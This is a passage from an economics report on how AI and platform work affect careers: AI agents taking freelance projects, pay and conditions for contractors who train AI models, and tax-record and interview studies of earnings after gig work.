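If the agent succeeds on 2.5 percent of projects, a client would try it first only when a freelancer charges more than $1,600. If it succeeds on 41.3 percent, the threshold is about $97. Freelancers who charge $200 for a project would then lose about 41 percent of such projects unless they cut their fee by more than half. The costs here are invented, and a client who cannot recognise poor work would also bear the cost of mistakes.

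The score leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as finding clients, working out what someone with a vague idea wants, making revisions and answering for mistakes. It is also an average, so an agent might complete most projects in one trade and almost none in another. But the score can also understate the loss of work. An agent that gets a project nearly right fails the test, yet a client might then pay a freelancer for one hour of repairs instead of ten hours of work. Freelancers can also use the agent themselves, and whether that raises their income depends on who benefits from the time saved.

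### Junior hiring in ordinary firms

The pattern by experience is somewhat different among employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Payroll records do not show which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell at adopting firms relative to the others, mainly because adopting firms hired fewer people, while senior employment kept rising.

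Experience seems to have protected employees better than a strong record protected writers on Upwork. This may be partly because a senior employee also supervises people, knows the firm's customers and takes responsibility for decisions, whereas a freelancer often sells one finished piece of work. The comparison is loose, since age and seniority are not the same as a high rating. Beginners have fewer openings both in firms and on freelance sites, so they have fewer places to gain the experience that protects older workers.

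### Companies that buy professional judgement

Generative AI has also created freelance work. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that current AI development favours cutting costs over creating new jobs. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) identifies the professionals who train the models, usually as contractors, as one clear exception. Surge AI, Turing and Mercor recruit them for AI developers. Mercor began in 2023, and investors now value it at $10 billion. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor as hiring people from many professions to teach models to work in a more human way, although some executives reassure workers that emotional intelligence will protect them from AI.

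Software does the first round of sorting. Mercor's automated interviewer holds a structured video conversation of about 20 minutes with each candidate, according to the investment firm Contrary Research, and the company had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Human recruiters would need 156,000 hours to interview that many people for 20 minutes each. When another interview costs almost nothing, a platform has little reason to limit applications and can keep a large reserve of approved workers. In the replaceability bargain, this reduces k, the cost of bringing in someone else.

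The journalist Josh Dzieza described the work of training AI models in a 2026 feature for The Verge, based on interviews with more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms. Some write "rubrics", detailed checklists of what makes an answer good. Others write the ideal answer, grade a model's attempts or look for requests that it cannot handle. Lawyers and consultants may spend days producing documents for an imaginary company so that a model can practise in it. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists' tasks as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

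Pay depends heavily on credentials. The website AI Productivity lists hourly rates of $250 for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for someone who captions videos. Dzieza reports that a large project tagging Instagram videos for Meta paid $21 an hour and later $16.

| Work | Hourly rate | Paid hours needed to earn $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | $250 | 4 |
| Poet | $150 | 7 |
| Video captioner | $45 | 22 |
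| Video tagger, first contract | $21 | 48 |
| Video tagger, second contract | $16 | 63 |

Bargaining theory would predict much of this range even if every hour were equally valuable to the AI developer. A dermatologist can return to well-paid work with patients, so the platform has to offer more than it would to a video editor who has lost their usual work and will accept less. Specialists may also provide more valuable material, and the rates alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from that and how much from bargaining power.

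### Advertised rates and paid hours

Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. The company told The Verge that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If it pays out $2 million every day, workers average about $470 a week, or about $330 if it pays only on weekdays. At $45 an hour, that is roughly 7 to 10 hours of paid work a week. The two figures may come from different months, and the average hides wide differences between workers, but it suggests that a high hourly rate seldom brings a full-time income.

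Dzieza interviewed Katya, a former journalist who had worked in content marketing until AI largely automated her work. She joined a well-paid project that Mercor paused two days later and then cancelled. A later project gave her harder tasks for $8 less an hour. She had applied for dozens of jobs on the platform and got three. Another interviewee, a linguist, had steady work for a year, until the models became so good that he could no longer find enough questions they got wrong. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote the article. Some people do well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

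The interruptions partly reflect how developers buy training material. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then stops to see whether they helped. It may come back with different instructions, need only organic chemists, or move on to biology. Contractors are not paid between batches. Mercor's spokesperson told The Verge that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

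A company can also end a project and restart it at lower pay. Mercor closed the video-tagging project, which had about 5,000 workers, and offered the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. It justified the change by promising steadier work and a higher limit on hours, but a worker would need 31 percent more hours to earn as much as before. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, yet people there kept working.

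Mercor's workers also install software called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers. It can mark time as unproductive, which may reduce their pay, and it prompts them to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Data companies say they need such tools to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI for the tasks. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the target time for one kind of task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Some workers stopped the clock and kept working unpaid to avoid missing their targets. At $50 an hour, a task with a target of three and a half hours pays $175. If it takes six hours, the worker earns about $29 an hour, although the platform's records still show $50.

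People who agree to speak to a reporter may have had worse experiences than others, but other sources give similar accounts. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, describes low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training and dead-end jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more alongside precarious conditions. A researcher at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making in Australia, found that workers in richer countries with doctorates or similar qualifications can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that tasks paying this much are rare. Most of the data workers the researcher interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day.

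### Experience that workers cannot show

Training AI could in principle advance a worker's career. Writing down exactly what makes a contract or a diagnosis good is a demanding skill, and several rival companies pay for it. But the confidentiality agreements make it hard for workers to use that experience to find other work. Workers often don't know which developer they are working for, and they are allowed to describe their tasks only in general terms. Someone who has spent a year improving a leading model's legal reasoning can tell a law firm little more than that they provided legal expertise to an AI company.

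Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told The Verge that this secrecy gives developers power over prices, because workers who cannot prove what they have done cannot "demand what they're worth". In terms of the bargaining model, the agreements stop good work from improving a worker's outside option. A freelancer on Upwork can show clients a public score, but a data worker's record stays with the platform, which can use it to decide whether to keep inviting the worker to jobs.

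Learning a platform's tasks and rules does not lead to seniority either. The next project may need a different profession, and an expert who succeeds in teaching a model reduces demand for the same lessons. Recruitment still continues. On 30 November 2026, the science writer John Horgan published a Mercor recruiting email in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*. The email invited him to join a network of "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output.

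### Who gains from a written standard

Becker's theory of training depends on the fact that nobody can use a worker's skill without that worker's permission. Writing the skill down weakens this protection. A radiographer who teaches a colleague to spot blurred images must still be present to use their own skill, but if they write a good rubric for the task, a developer can use it to train AI models any number of times. The radiographer is paid by the hour, and the developer keeps whatever the rubric later earns.

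Many of these workers know that they may be helping to replace themselves. Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal, as repeated by Futurism, that she joked about "training AI to take my job someday". Refusing the work would not necessarily save her job. In a hypothetical case, a thousand experts can each earn $10,000 by selling rubrics, but a model trained on all their work will cost each of them $15,000 in later income. An expert who refuses alone gives up the $10,000 and still loses the $15,000, because the model will be built anyway. Each expert therefore has a reason to sell, although all of them would be $5,000 better off if nobody did.

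Acemoglu told The Verge that workers may need organisations like unions to own their data collectively and stop companies from playing them off against one another. Such a group could refuse to sell the data for less than its members would later lose, which in this example means a fee above $15,000. It would have trouble stopping experts in other countries from accepting less, and a developer might learn the same standards from published work.

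There is a good case that the hourly fee is fair. Teachers and consultants also sell what they know without owning what their students and clients do with it. The expert keeps the skill, can sell it again to another company and bears no risk if the developer finds the material useless. A royalty would make the expert share that risk, and it would be hard to calculate how much one rubric out of hundreds of thousands had added to a model. Patients who cannot afford a dermatologist may also benefit when a dermatologist spends an afternoon teaching a model to recognise a dangerous mole.

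The comparison with consultants is less convincing for people who cannot name their clients or build a reputation from the work. It also assumes that the seller can comfortably refuse an offer, as a dermatologist with a full waiting room can refuse $250 an hour. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that 85 percent of her work had disappeared in a year. She took the video-tagging job at $21 an hour because she had to pay rent. Her pay reflected how little other work she could find, and would have been the same if her work had been worth ten times as much to the buyer.

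## Tax and payroll records: earnings years after gig work

Lindsay, the graphic designer, turned to gig work after losing most of her income. Many people start that way, so what they earn years later reflects the earlier loss as well as the gig work. Economists have tried to separate the two effects using tax, payroll and credit records. Their studies are the most direct evidence on long-run careers, but they measure the effects of gig work or of losing an ordinary job, and none isolates the effect of automated sorting.

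### Income often falls before gig work begins

Gig workers in Alberta earn $15,000 to $25,000 a year less than people in traditional jobs, according to a study covered by Global News. This gap may overstate how much gig work lowers earnings, because the same people might have earned less anyway. Hensvik and Adermon cite research by the economist Dmitri Koustas, who found in personal finance data that household income and assets decline before people start gig work.

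Job loss is one reason people enter gig work. Jeon and Ostrovsky, in *The impact of firm closures and job loss on participation in gig work*, used Canadian records to study people whose employers shut down. Closures are useful to study because they put a firm's best workers out of a job along with its worst. Losing a job this way roughly doubled the chance of entering gig work in that year and the next. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Driving the Gig Economy*, used American tax data and found that displaced workers saw ride-hailing as a much more attractive fallback than driving a taxi.

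Even a comparison limited to people who lost their jobs can mislead, because those who took up gig work may have had no other offers. Researchers need a change in access to gig work that doesn't also change who the workers are.

### Jackson's study of the unemployed

The launch of platforms in different places at different times provided such a change. Jackson (2020), in *Essays in public economics*, studied how gig work affected Americans who became unemployed. She combined the geographic spread of platforms with each person's propensity for gig work, meaning their likelihood of taking it up when it is available. Comparing people by propensity avoids comparing those who chose gig work with those who turned it down.

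Suppose that before platforms reach a city, unemployed people with a high propensity for gig work earn $20,000 three years after losing their jobs, and those with a low propensity earn $24,000. After the platforms arrive, the figures are $20,500 and $26,000. Both groups earn more, perhaps because the economy has improved, but the gap between them has grown by $1,500. If the gap stayed the same over those years in cities still without platforms, the estimated effect of platform access on the high-propensity group is a loss of $1,500 a year.

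Jackson found that access to gig work reduced earnings losses at first, but led to larger losses two to four years later. People who took up platform work after becoming unemployed were also less likely to return to ordinary employment. Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2021) say in *Gig Labor* that the later losses have been interpreted as a sign that people passed up traditional jobs.

Whether access to gig work harms a worker overall depends on the size of the early gain and the later losses. If access raises income by $1,500 in the first year and lowers it by $1,000 in each of the next three, the worker ends up $1,500 behind. If the later losses are $300 a year, the worker ends up $600 ahead. Losses that continued beyond the fourth year would eventually outweigh almost any early gain. The early money may also be worth more to someone who would otherwise miss the rent.

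This kind of estimate also averages over everyone with access to the platforms, including people who never drive or deliver. If access lowers average earnings by $300 and one person in ten takes up gig work because of it, those people lose an average of $3,000 each, provided the platforms do not affect anyone else's earnings.

That condition may not hold. People with a high propensity to drive for ride-hailing apps probably include some who drove taxis. Fos and colleagues cite research showing that Uber increased the competition taxi drivers faced, so a former taxi driver could earn less after Uber arrived without ever driving for it.

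Access to platforms may also change who claims unemployment benefits, which matters because Jackson studied people who received them. If those with the best prospects start driving instead of claiming, the remaining claimants will have worse prospects on average. For example, if 4 percent of likely drivers stopped claiming, and they would have earned 25 percent more than the average claimant, average earnings among the rest would fall by about 1 percent even though nobody's career had changed. This could explain only a small later loss in earnings.

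### Uber as a cushion after a layoff

Fos and colleagues studied the first year after a layoff. They combined Uber's launch dates in about 120 American metropolitan areas with linked records of layoffs, unemployment benefits, debts and car registrations held by the credit bureau Equifax. Because Uber generally required a car less than 15 years old, they compared laid-off people whose cars were 10 to 15 years old with those whose cars were 15 to 20 years old, before and after Uber arrived. Their main sample covers about 263,000 layoffs between 2011 and 2016.

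In simplified form, the equation is

outcome = η × (after layoff × Uber in the area × eligible car) + person + local conditions + car age + error.

Here η is the extra change after a layoff for people who could drive for Uber with the car they already owned. The terms for local conditions and car age let the effect of a layoff vary by city and car age. Owners of newer cars may be richer, which would bias η only if wealth began to matter more after layoffs just as Uber arrived. Fos and colleagues found no sign of such a change in the two years before each launch.

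The Foster School of Business's *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* describes the version published in 2025, whose results differ somewhat from those in the 2021 working paper.

| Effect of access to Uber after a layoff | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $789 lower | $689 lower |
| Chance of receiving unemployment benefits | 3.8% lower | 3.3% lower |
| Chance of being behind on debt payments | 3.8% lower | 4.9% lower |

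The percentages are relative to the usual rates. In the 2021 version, 13.7 percent of people were behind on at least one debt in a typical month after a layoff, and access to Uber lowered that share by about half a percentage point.

Leased cars provided another check, because leases usually limit mileage, which makes the cars less suitable for ride-hailing. In a broader sample of car owners, those with a lease saw smaller effects on total debt and missed payments than those without one, as one would expect if the benefit came from driving.

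The evidence is stronger on the direction of these effects than on their size. In the 2021 version, the difference in debt reached nearly $1,000 within about three months of the layoff. If only one eligible owner in ten drove, each driver would have had to reduce their debt by almost $10,000. Fos and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers grossed about $19 an hour in 2015. At that rate, a driver would have had to work about 40 hours a week for three months and spend none of the earnings on food or fuel. Either many more than one in ten drove, or the estimated difference in debt is too high. Jordan Nickerson, one of the four researchers, told the Foster School of Business that "we can't properly gauge the magnitude", because Uber did not share data on who drove.

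Among people who found another job, those who could drive for Uber earned about $81 a month more than they otherwise would have, a gain of 2.6 percent. They also took about a week (0.24 months) longer to find the job. At average pay of $3,103 a month, that extra time out of work costs about $745, which the higher pay recovers in a little over nine months, or sooner with income from driving. Fos and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because they could see new jobs only at employers that used an Equifax verification service.

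### How both findings can be true

A laid-off worker can pay the bills by driving and still earn less three years later. Fos and colleagues tracked debts and benefits for 12 months after the layoff, while the losses in Jackson's study appear from the second year. The two studies also cover different people. Only about 13 percent of the workers in Fos's sample received unemployment benefits after the layoff, so most would not have been in a study of benefit recipients.

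The 2.6 percent rise in pay on re-employment is harder to reconcile with the later losses Jackson found, but it applies only to people who went back to ordinary jobs. Suppose that without Uber, 90 of 100 laid-off workers find jobs paying $3,000 a month and ten earn nothing. With Uber, 80 find jobs paying $3,078, ten keep driving for $1,500 and ten earn nothing. Pay among those who find jobs is 2.6 percent higher with Uber, but average income across all 100 is lower, at about $2,612 instead of $2,700.

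Fos and colleagues found that access to Uber also helped people who were back in ordinary jobs within a year. For them, driving was temporary work between jobs, but Jackson's finding on re-employment suggests that others kept driving. An average effect can hide the difference between these groups, and policies that help one may do little for the other. A driver who plans to leave within months needs enough income to keep looking for a job, while someone who has driven for three years may need a way to show an employer what they can do.

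Unemployment benefit levels may influence how people use gig work between jobs. In January 2014, the maximum weekly benefit was $679 in Massachusetts and $235 in Mississippi. Debt and missed payments fell more after Uber's arrival in states with lower maximum benefits. The change in the number of people receiving benefits also differed between the two groups of states, but that difference could be due to chance. Someone living on $235 a week has more reason to take the first available work, even if a longer search would lead to a better job.

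### Search, skill or preference

One possible cause of the later losses Jackson found is that gig work takes time away from looking for a job. A person who drives 40 hours a week has less time to write applications and loses pay by going to a daytime interview. This explanation predicts that fewer people return to ordinary jobs, as Jackson found. It doesn't predict lower pay for those who do return, and the evidence from Fos and colleagues, though limited, suggests that their pay was slightly higher.

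If workers lose skills while they drive, those who return should earn less per hour, with larger losses after longer absences and in more skilled occupations. The 2.6 percent gain is evidence against this for people who returned fairly soon, but it is weak evidence about an engineer who drives for three years while the software in the field changes.

A worker can also fall behind without losing any skills, by missing the raises that come with experience. If an office job brings raises of 3 percent a year, someone who drives for two years and then returns at their old pay will earn about 6 percent less than a colleague who stayed. This loss appears gradually, which fits the timing in Jackson's study, although slower re-employment would fit it too.

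Some gig workers learn things they can use later. Denes, Lagaras and Tsoutsoura (2025), in *Entrepreneurship and the Gig Economy*, used US tax returns to track new firms and found that gig workers tended to start firms in industries similar to their gig work. These firms were less likely to survive but performed better. The economists conclude that learning on the job encourages people to start businesses. NBER's *The Gig Economy and Entrepreneurship* also mentions that gig work may make starting a firm less risky by giving founders an income to fall back on. Fallback income is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the new firms tend to be in related industries. But people may also have chosen gigs in industries that already interested them.

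Finally, workers may accept lower earnings because they value control over their time. IZA World of Labor's *The gig economy* cites a 2018 estimate that 78 percent of independent workers in the United States preferred being independent to holding a traditional job. That share had risen as unemployment fell, which could happen without anyone coming to like independence more. If 30 of 100 independent workers want a regular job and 15 of them find one, the share of independent workers who prefer independence rises from 70 to 82 percent.

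In tax records, a parent who chooses to drive 20 hours a week looks the same as someone who wants 40 hours and can't get them, because both have low incomes and no employer. The parent may be better off than in a full-time job, in which case lower earnings would be a poor measure of harm. Linking Jackson's records to a survey on whether people were looking for other work would help separate the two groups.

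The lower rate at which gig workers go back to ordinary jobs could therefore reflect less job searching, a preference for flexibility, or both. Lost skill is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Most platform workers also have an ordinary job, so only some participants can have given one up to drive.

### An older test with temporary jobs

Temporary-help agencies offered quick work to people without jobs long before platforms did. In a 2010 study, the economists David Autor and Susan Houseman looked at a Detroit welfare-to-work programme that assigned participants to job-placement contractors in rotation. Some contractors placed more people in temporary jobs than others. Because participants did not choose their contractor, the assignment was close to random.

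For example, suppose one contractor places 30 of every 100 participants in temporary jobs and another places 10, and they are otherwise equally good. If the first contractor's participants later earn $100 a year less on average, the 20 extra temporary placements account for a loss of $10,000 a year per 100 participants, or $500 per extra placement. Comparing everyone assigned to each contractor avoids the problem that people who take temporary jobs may differ from those who don't.

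As Hensvik and Adermon summarise the results, temporary placements raised earnings in the short run, but lower earnings and less frequent employment later offset the gains. This pattern resembles Jackson's, though it comes from a different method, different workers and a time before ride-hailing apps. Placements directly with an employer raised later earnings, so the kind of job seems to have mattered.

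The comparison with gig work is imperfect. An agency worker spends days or weeks in a client's workplace and may get a permanent offer there, which seldom happens to a courier. But couriers can usually choose their hours, so they can fit a job search around their work. Still, the Detroit results show that easy access to work can have disappointing long-run effects even when no software ranks workers. If Jackson's finding has the same cause, automated sorting may explain little of it.

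### What losing a low-wage job costs

The value of gig work after a layoff also depends on how easily a worker could find another ordinary job. Many economists have assumed that low-wage workers can do this easily, since one office-cleaning job, for example, pays about as much as another. Rose and Shem-Tov (2023) tested this assumption in *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, using earnings records from 20 states and the District of Columbia linked to a large national survey.

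The economists followed more than 230,000 people who worked full time for $15 an hour or less, in 2020 dollars, between 2001 and 2008. Common occupations included cook, janitor, driver and shop assistant. The economists compared workers whose firms then shrank sharply with workers at similar firms that did not, in the same place, industry and period. This comparison largely rules out local recessions as an explanation and avoids treating people who quit for a better job as if they had been laid off.

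Six years after losing their jobs, these workers earned 13 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their losses over the period totaled more than $40,000, about 130 percent of a year's pay before the job loss. Most of the long-run loss came from working less rather than from lower hourly wages. In the survey, people who had lost their jobs were 5.8 percentage points less likely to be employed, on average, in the fourth to sixth years afterward. Over the same years, they also worked nearly a month less per year and three fewer hours in a usual week.

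Rose and Shem-Tov repeated the analysis for people who had earned more:

| | $15 an hour or less | $15 to $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings six years after job loss | 13% lower | 17% lower |
| Main reason for the loss | Less work | Lower hourly pay |
| Did losses vary with time in the old job? | No evidence that they did | Yes |

The last row suggests that better-paid workers lost the value of skills that were useful mainly to their old employer. Low-wage workers with many years in a job lost no more than recent hires, so such skills probably explain little of their loss. They seem to have lost full-time jobs that were hard to replace.

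Rose and Shem-Tov fitted a model of job search to these results. In the model, low-wage workers get a job offer about once every three and a half months, but nearly 95 percent of offers pay less than $32,000 a year, roughly full-time pay at $15 an hour. So a worker would wait five or six years on average for an offer above that level. They estimate from the model that having a full-time job at $15 an hour is worth about $20,000 more than being unemployed, or more than seven months' pay.

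Low-wage jobs are therefore not interchangeable to workers, even if employers can easily replace the people who hold them. A hotel may replace a cleaner within a week, while the cleaner spends years looking for another job with 40 hours a week. The cleaner's outside option includes the wage at the hotel next door, but also the risk of months without work and the chance that the next job offers only 25 hours. The cleaner therefore has reason to accept poor treatment to keep the job.

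This may help explain why Uber's arrival softened the effects of a layoff. Displaced low-wage workers lacked hours, and they could get hours on an app open to newcomers without waiting for a job offer. The workers whom Rose and Shem-Tov studied lost their jobs too early for ride-hailing apps to have helped them much, so the 13 percent is close to what job loss cost without platforms. It isn't an estimate of what a courier loses when DoorDash closes an account. Someone who can open another app the same evening may lose much less, but a full-time courier with a high tier on one app and few orders on the others could lose more than you would expect from how easy the other apps are to join.

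Software could be part of the reason full-time hours are scarce. Rose and Shem-Tov list scheduling technology that favours part-time, variable shifts among the things that may make replacement work harder to find. They did not test this, but if they are right, algorithmic management can affect careers at ordinary employers too.

### Later careers and pensions in Canada

People who start gig work in their fifties have less time to make up for lost earnings. In *Impact of Gig Work on Earnings and Retirement Readiness for Canadians*, McGee and Layden used tax data on workers aged 50 to 59. Men's total annual earnings typically fell by 3 percent in the first three years after they entered gig work, while women's generally held steady. Employers contributed less to both groups' pensions, and neither group made up for it by saving more.

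A 3 percent fall is $1,800 for someone earning $60,000 a year. Part of the fall may come from men who were already cutting back before retirement, in which case gig work would be a sign of the change rather than its cause. The pension result is more useful because a study of earnings alone would miss it. If an employer's contribution falls by $1,000 a year for ten years, a worker retires with at least $10,000 less, even if their take-home pay never changed.

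McGee and Layden count anyone who reports less than $30,000 of self-employment income as a gig worker, so a piano teacher with a few pupils is in the same category as a courier. More than 90 percent of the older gig workers also had income from ordinary employment. The results therefore mostly describe people who did gig work on the side, and provide little evidence about those who left a career for app-based work.

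People's choices about what to report can also distort studies based on tax returns. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2024), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, found that some Americans reported more self-employment income when doing so brought a tax advantage, with no matching change in the payments that firms reported. Suppose a cleaner earns $3,000 in cash every year and starts declaring it after losing another job. Her recorded self-employment income rises by $3,000, although she does no more cleaning than before. Payments reported by platforms avoid this problem, but they do not show what a driver spent on fuel and repairs.

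### Linking a worker's ranking to later pay

When a platform enters a city, it brings open sign-up, pay by the task, contractor status and sorting software together. The comparisons by Jackson and by Fos and colleagues measure the combined effect. If the later losses came entirely from time away from ordinary jobs, a platform that assigned work at random would cause them too. The American results also predate Uber's trip-by-trip pay, so they cannot measure its effect on careers.

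Isolating the effect of sorting would require linking a platform's rankings to tax records. For couriers close to a cut-off, a simple version of the equation would be

earnings five years later = δ × (just below the cut-off) + f(score) + error,

where f(score) allows for the fact that couriers with higher scores may earn more anyway, and δ is the effect of falling on the wrong side of the line. The comparison works only if couriers just below the cut-off resemble those just above it. That would fail if the most determined ones, knowing where the line is, took extra orders to stay above it. An unusually large number of couriers just over the line would be a warning sign.

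The study would also need a large sample. If annual earnings typically vary by $20,000 from one person to the next, detecting a $1,000 difference with reasonable confidence takes about 6,300 couriers on each side of the cut-off. Estimating f(score) as well would require more. DoorDash has enough couriers, but platforms have little incentive to share such records.

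## Interviews and surveys: why workers stay, learn or leave

Interviews and surveys can help researchers learn why a driver stays on an app for three years. She may have stopped looking for other work, looked and found nothing, or decided that she likes driving, and tax records cannot distinguish these cases. Workers can also describe how they think the software affects what they learn and whom they meet. Interviews and surveys are less useful for estimating how common each case is, because researchers mostly reach people who are still on the platforms.

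### Motives, skills and contacts

For *Boundaryless careers and algorithmic constraints in the gig economy* (2021), Duggan, Sherman and colleagues interviewed 32 food couriers and 24 ride-hailing drivers in Ireland, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States in 2018 and 2019. They wanted to know whether app work gives workers three things that help them move between employers: a sense of why they work and where they are heading, skills that other employers want, and contacts who might lead to a job.

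Couriers knew the work was insecure, but many had decided to accept it, and some felt that their earnings depended on their own effort. Drivers were more negative. Most had planned to stay only a short time when they joined, often after losing a job, but had no immediate plans to leave.

Both groups found it hard to build skills. Several people had asked the platform how to do the job well and received no useful answer. When one driver volunteered for a drivers' advisory council, the company's local representative told him he would be perfect for it, then never contacted him again. Couriers said they followed the app's instructions without knowing the reasons for them. Drivers said they could see in advance how far a trip would take them only if they kept accepting most trips, so those who declined more trips had less information for deciding which to accept.

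Workers lacked contacts most of all. Drivers waited alone in their cars, and some had never dealt with a human being at Uber. Couriers could swap advice with each other in WhatsApp groups and at informal meeting points in city centres, but other couriers are less likely than a manager to know of a better job.

Duggan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic management is the main barrier to developing a career. Their interviews only partly support this, because they included no similar workers with human dispatchers. A taxi driver who takes orders by radio also works alone and has little chance of promotion. The software is more clearly responsible for hidden trip details and unexplained penalties, and a driver who fears deactivation but doesn't know what causes it cannot learn from a mistake.

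A courier in the study said that after three years with Deliveroo, he "might as well have joined this morning", but the list of participants gives his time in the job as seven months. One of the two figures must be wrong. His complaint does fit DoorDash's rules, which don't count length of service when setting a courier's tier.

### When temporary work lasts

*Short-term fit, long-term trap* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Relations*, examines why low-skilled gig workers remain stuck in work they meant to be temporary, and argues that platforms can gradually trap them. The researchers used grounded theory, which means building an explanation from the material they collect instead of testing one chosen in advance. This is a good way to discover how workers might become trapped, but it cannot show how many are.

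The interviews by Duggan and colleagues suggest how such a process could work. Someone between jobs signs up because it is quick. She stays because the hours suit her and she would lose her good ratings by leaving. One driver who had planned to stay a few months was still driving after three years for these two reasons. Meanwhile, the worker gains no reference from a manager and few useful contacts. By the time she wants to leave, she depends on the income and has fewer alternatives. In the bargaining model, this weaker outside option means she will accept worse offers than she would have at the start. But Duggan and colleagues interviewed each worker only once, so they could not observe anyone going through all these steps.

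The job may also change after people join. *From Flexible Labour to 'Sticky Labour'* (Sun, Chen and Rani, 2023) used interviews and surveys of Chinese food-delivery workers from 2018 and 2019, and found that the work was becoming less flexible. A rider who joined to choose his own hours could lose that benefit as leaving became harder.

Workers can stay in a job for years without being trapped in it. Feenstra-Verschure's *From job immobility to "locked at the job"* defines workers as locked at a job if they are dissatisfied and do nothing about it because they see few other opportunities. A driver who stays because she enjoys the convenience is not locked, since she is not dissatisfied. The definition also excludes a driver who hates the work but applies for other jobs every week, although she may be just as unable to leave as someone who meets both conditions.

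The definition depends on what workers believe about their chances, and those beliefs can be wrong. The hiring experiments found no clear penalty for gig work compared with unemployment, so a courier who has stopped applying because he thinks delivery work looks bad on a CV may be too pessimistic. Better information could help him, but it would do little for a driver who has applied widely and been turned down.

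### Five years on Upwork

*Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (Kim, Sawyer and Dunn, 2025) followed 105 Upwork freelancers from 2019 to 2024, with up to five rounds of interviews and surveys. Participants had to be active on the site, have earned at least $1,000 there and work with American clients.

Median monthly earnings on Upwork fell from $900 to $100 for women and from $1,300 to $275 for men. Women's median hours fell in the same proportion, from nine a week to one, so they seem to have earned less mainly because they worked less. Men's hours stayed at about five, which suggests that they earned less per hour. However, different people answered in different rounds of the survey, so the medians may not describe the same freelancers.

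Some decline was likely even if nothing had changed on Upwork, because freelancers have busy and slack periods, and a group chosen while active will tend to be less active later. The timing fits this explanation, since more than half of the fall in median earnings came between the first two rounds, well before ChatGPT was released.

The freelancers' plans changed later:

| Survey round | Women who saw Upwork as a long-term plan | Men who did | Women not currently seeking new jobs there | Men not seeking them |
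|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 74% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 67% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 38% | 43% | 42% | 22% |

Almost all of the drop came in the last round, when many people chose an answer that nobody had chosen before. If that answer was new to the questionnaire, it may have drawn people who would earlier have called Upwork a long-term plan. Among the 14 women and 18 men who gave any other answer in the last round, about 64 percent of the women and 56 percent of the men still had a long-term plan. The women's share was close to that in the round before, but these groups are small. Even so, about a third of all respondents in 2024 were no longer looking for jobs on the site, which would be unlikely if their careers there were thriving.

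The interviews link these careers more directly to automated sorting. Several women worried that they would lose their "top-rated" status if they took a break. One had lost hers after time away and did not know exactly why. Another wondered whether she could have a third child and keep her status, and wished Upwork offered a grace period. Another had answered clients from her hospital bed just after giving birth. Kim and colleagues call this a "platform-mediated motherhood penalty".

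To measure such a penalty, researchers would need to compare freelancers' search positions and job offers before and after a break. These interviews show only that freelancers fear one, but the fear alone can affect a career. A mother who doesn't know how long she can safely be away may keep taking small jobs to protect her badge when she would rather rest or train for something better.

Some women also ended up doing less skilled work. A designer with eight years of corporate experience had begun by producing whole e-books on Upwork, but by 2022 she was making single graphics for other people's projects. A former data analyst with a master's degree labelled data, proofread and worked as a virtual assistant. Both had young children and chose jobs that fitted around childcare, so the platform's software is not the only explanation. Several years of simple tasks could make it harder for them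 to return to their old professions.

### How a good rating can discourage learning

Freelancers have to arrange their own training. To find out what gets in the way, Imteyaz and Rajpal surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. Only people who had recently used generative AI to learn new skills could take part, so the results show what difficulties keen learners face but not how many freelancers keep learning.

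Earlier research that Imteyaz and Rajpal review gives two reasons why sorting might discourage people from trying unfamiliar work. A beginner's mistake can lead to a bad review that stays on the freelancer's record. Unstable algorithms also make it harder to know whether a new skill will pay off.

Suppose a web designer can take a familiar job for $300 or an unfamiliar one for $400. A bad review would cost her $2,000 in future work, and the chance of getting one is 1 percent on the familiar job and 10 percent on the unfamiliar one. After subtracting the expected losses of $20 and $200, the familiar job is worth $280 and the unfamiliar one $200, so she should take the unfamiliar job only if what she learns is worth more than $80. If the new skill would bring in $150 later, she should take it. But if there is an even chance that a change in the ranking will hide her profile from the clients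 who want that skill, the skill is worth only $75 on average, and she should take the familiar job.

Highly rated freelancers may have the most reason to avoid new kinds of work, because they have more reputation to lose than a freelancer with no reviews. In an ordinary firm, a colleague can check a beginner's work before the client sees it, and a mistake seldom goes on a public record.

Many of the freelancers interviewed learned whatever the next client wanted, which Imteyaz and Rajpal call "learning-as-survival". One had to learn a new project-management program for each client because every client used a different one. Such knowledge helps them win the next job but may be of little use after it.

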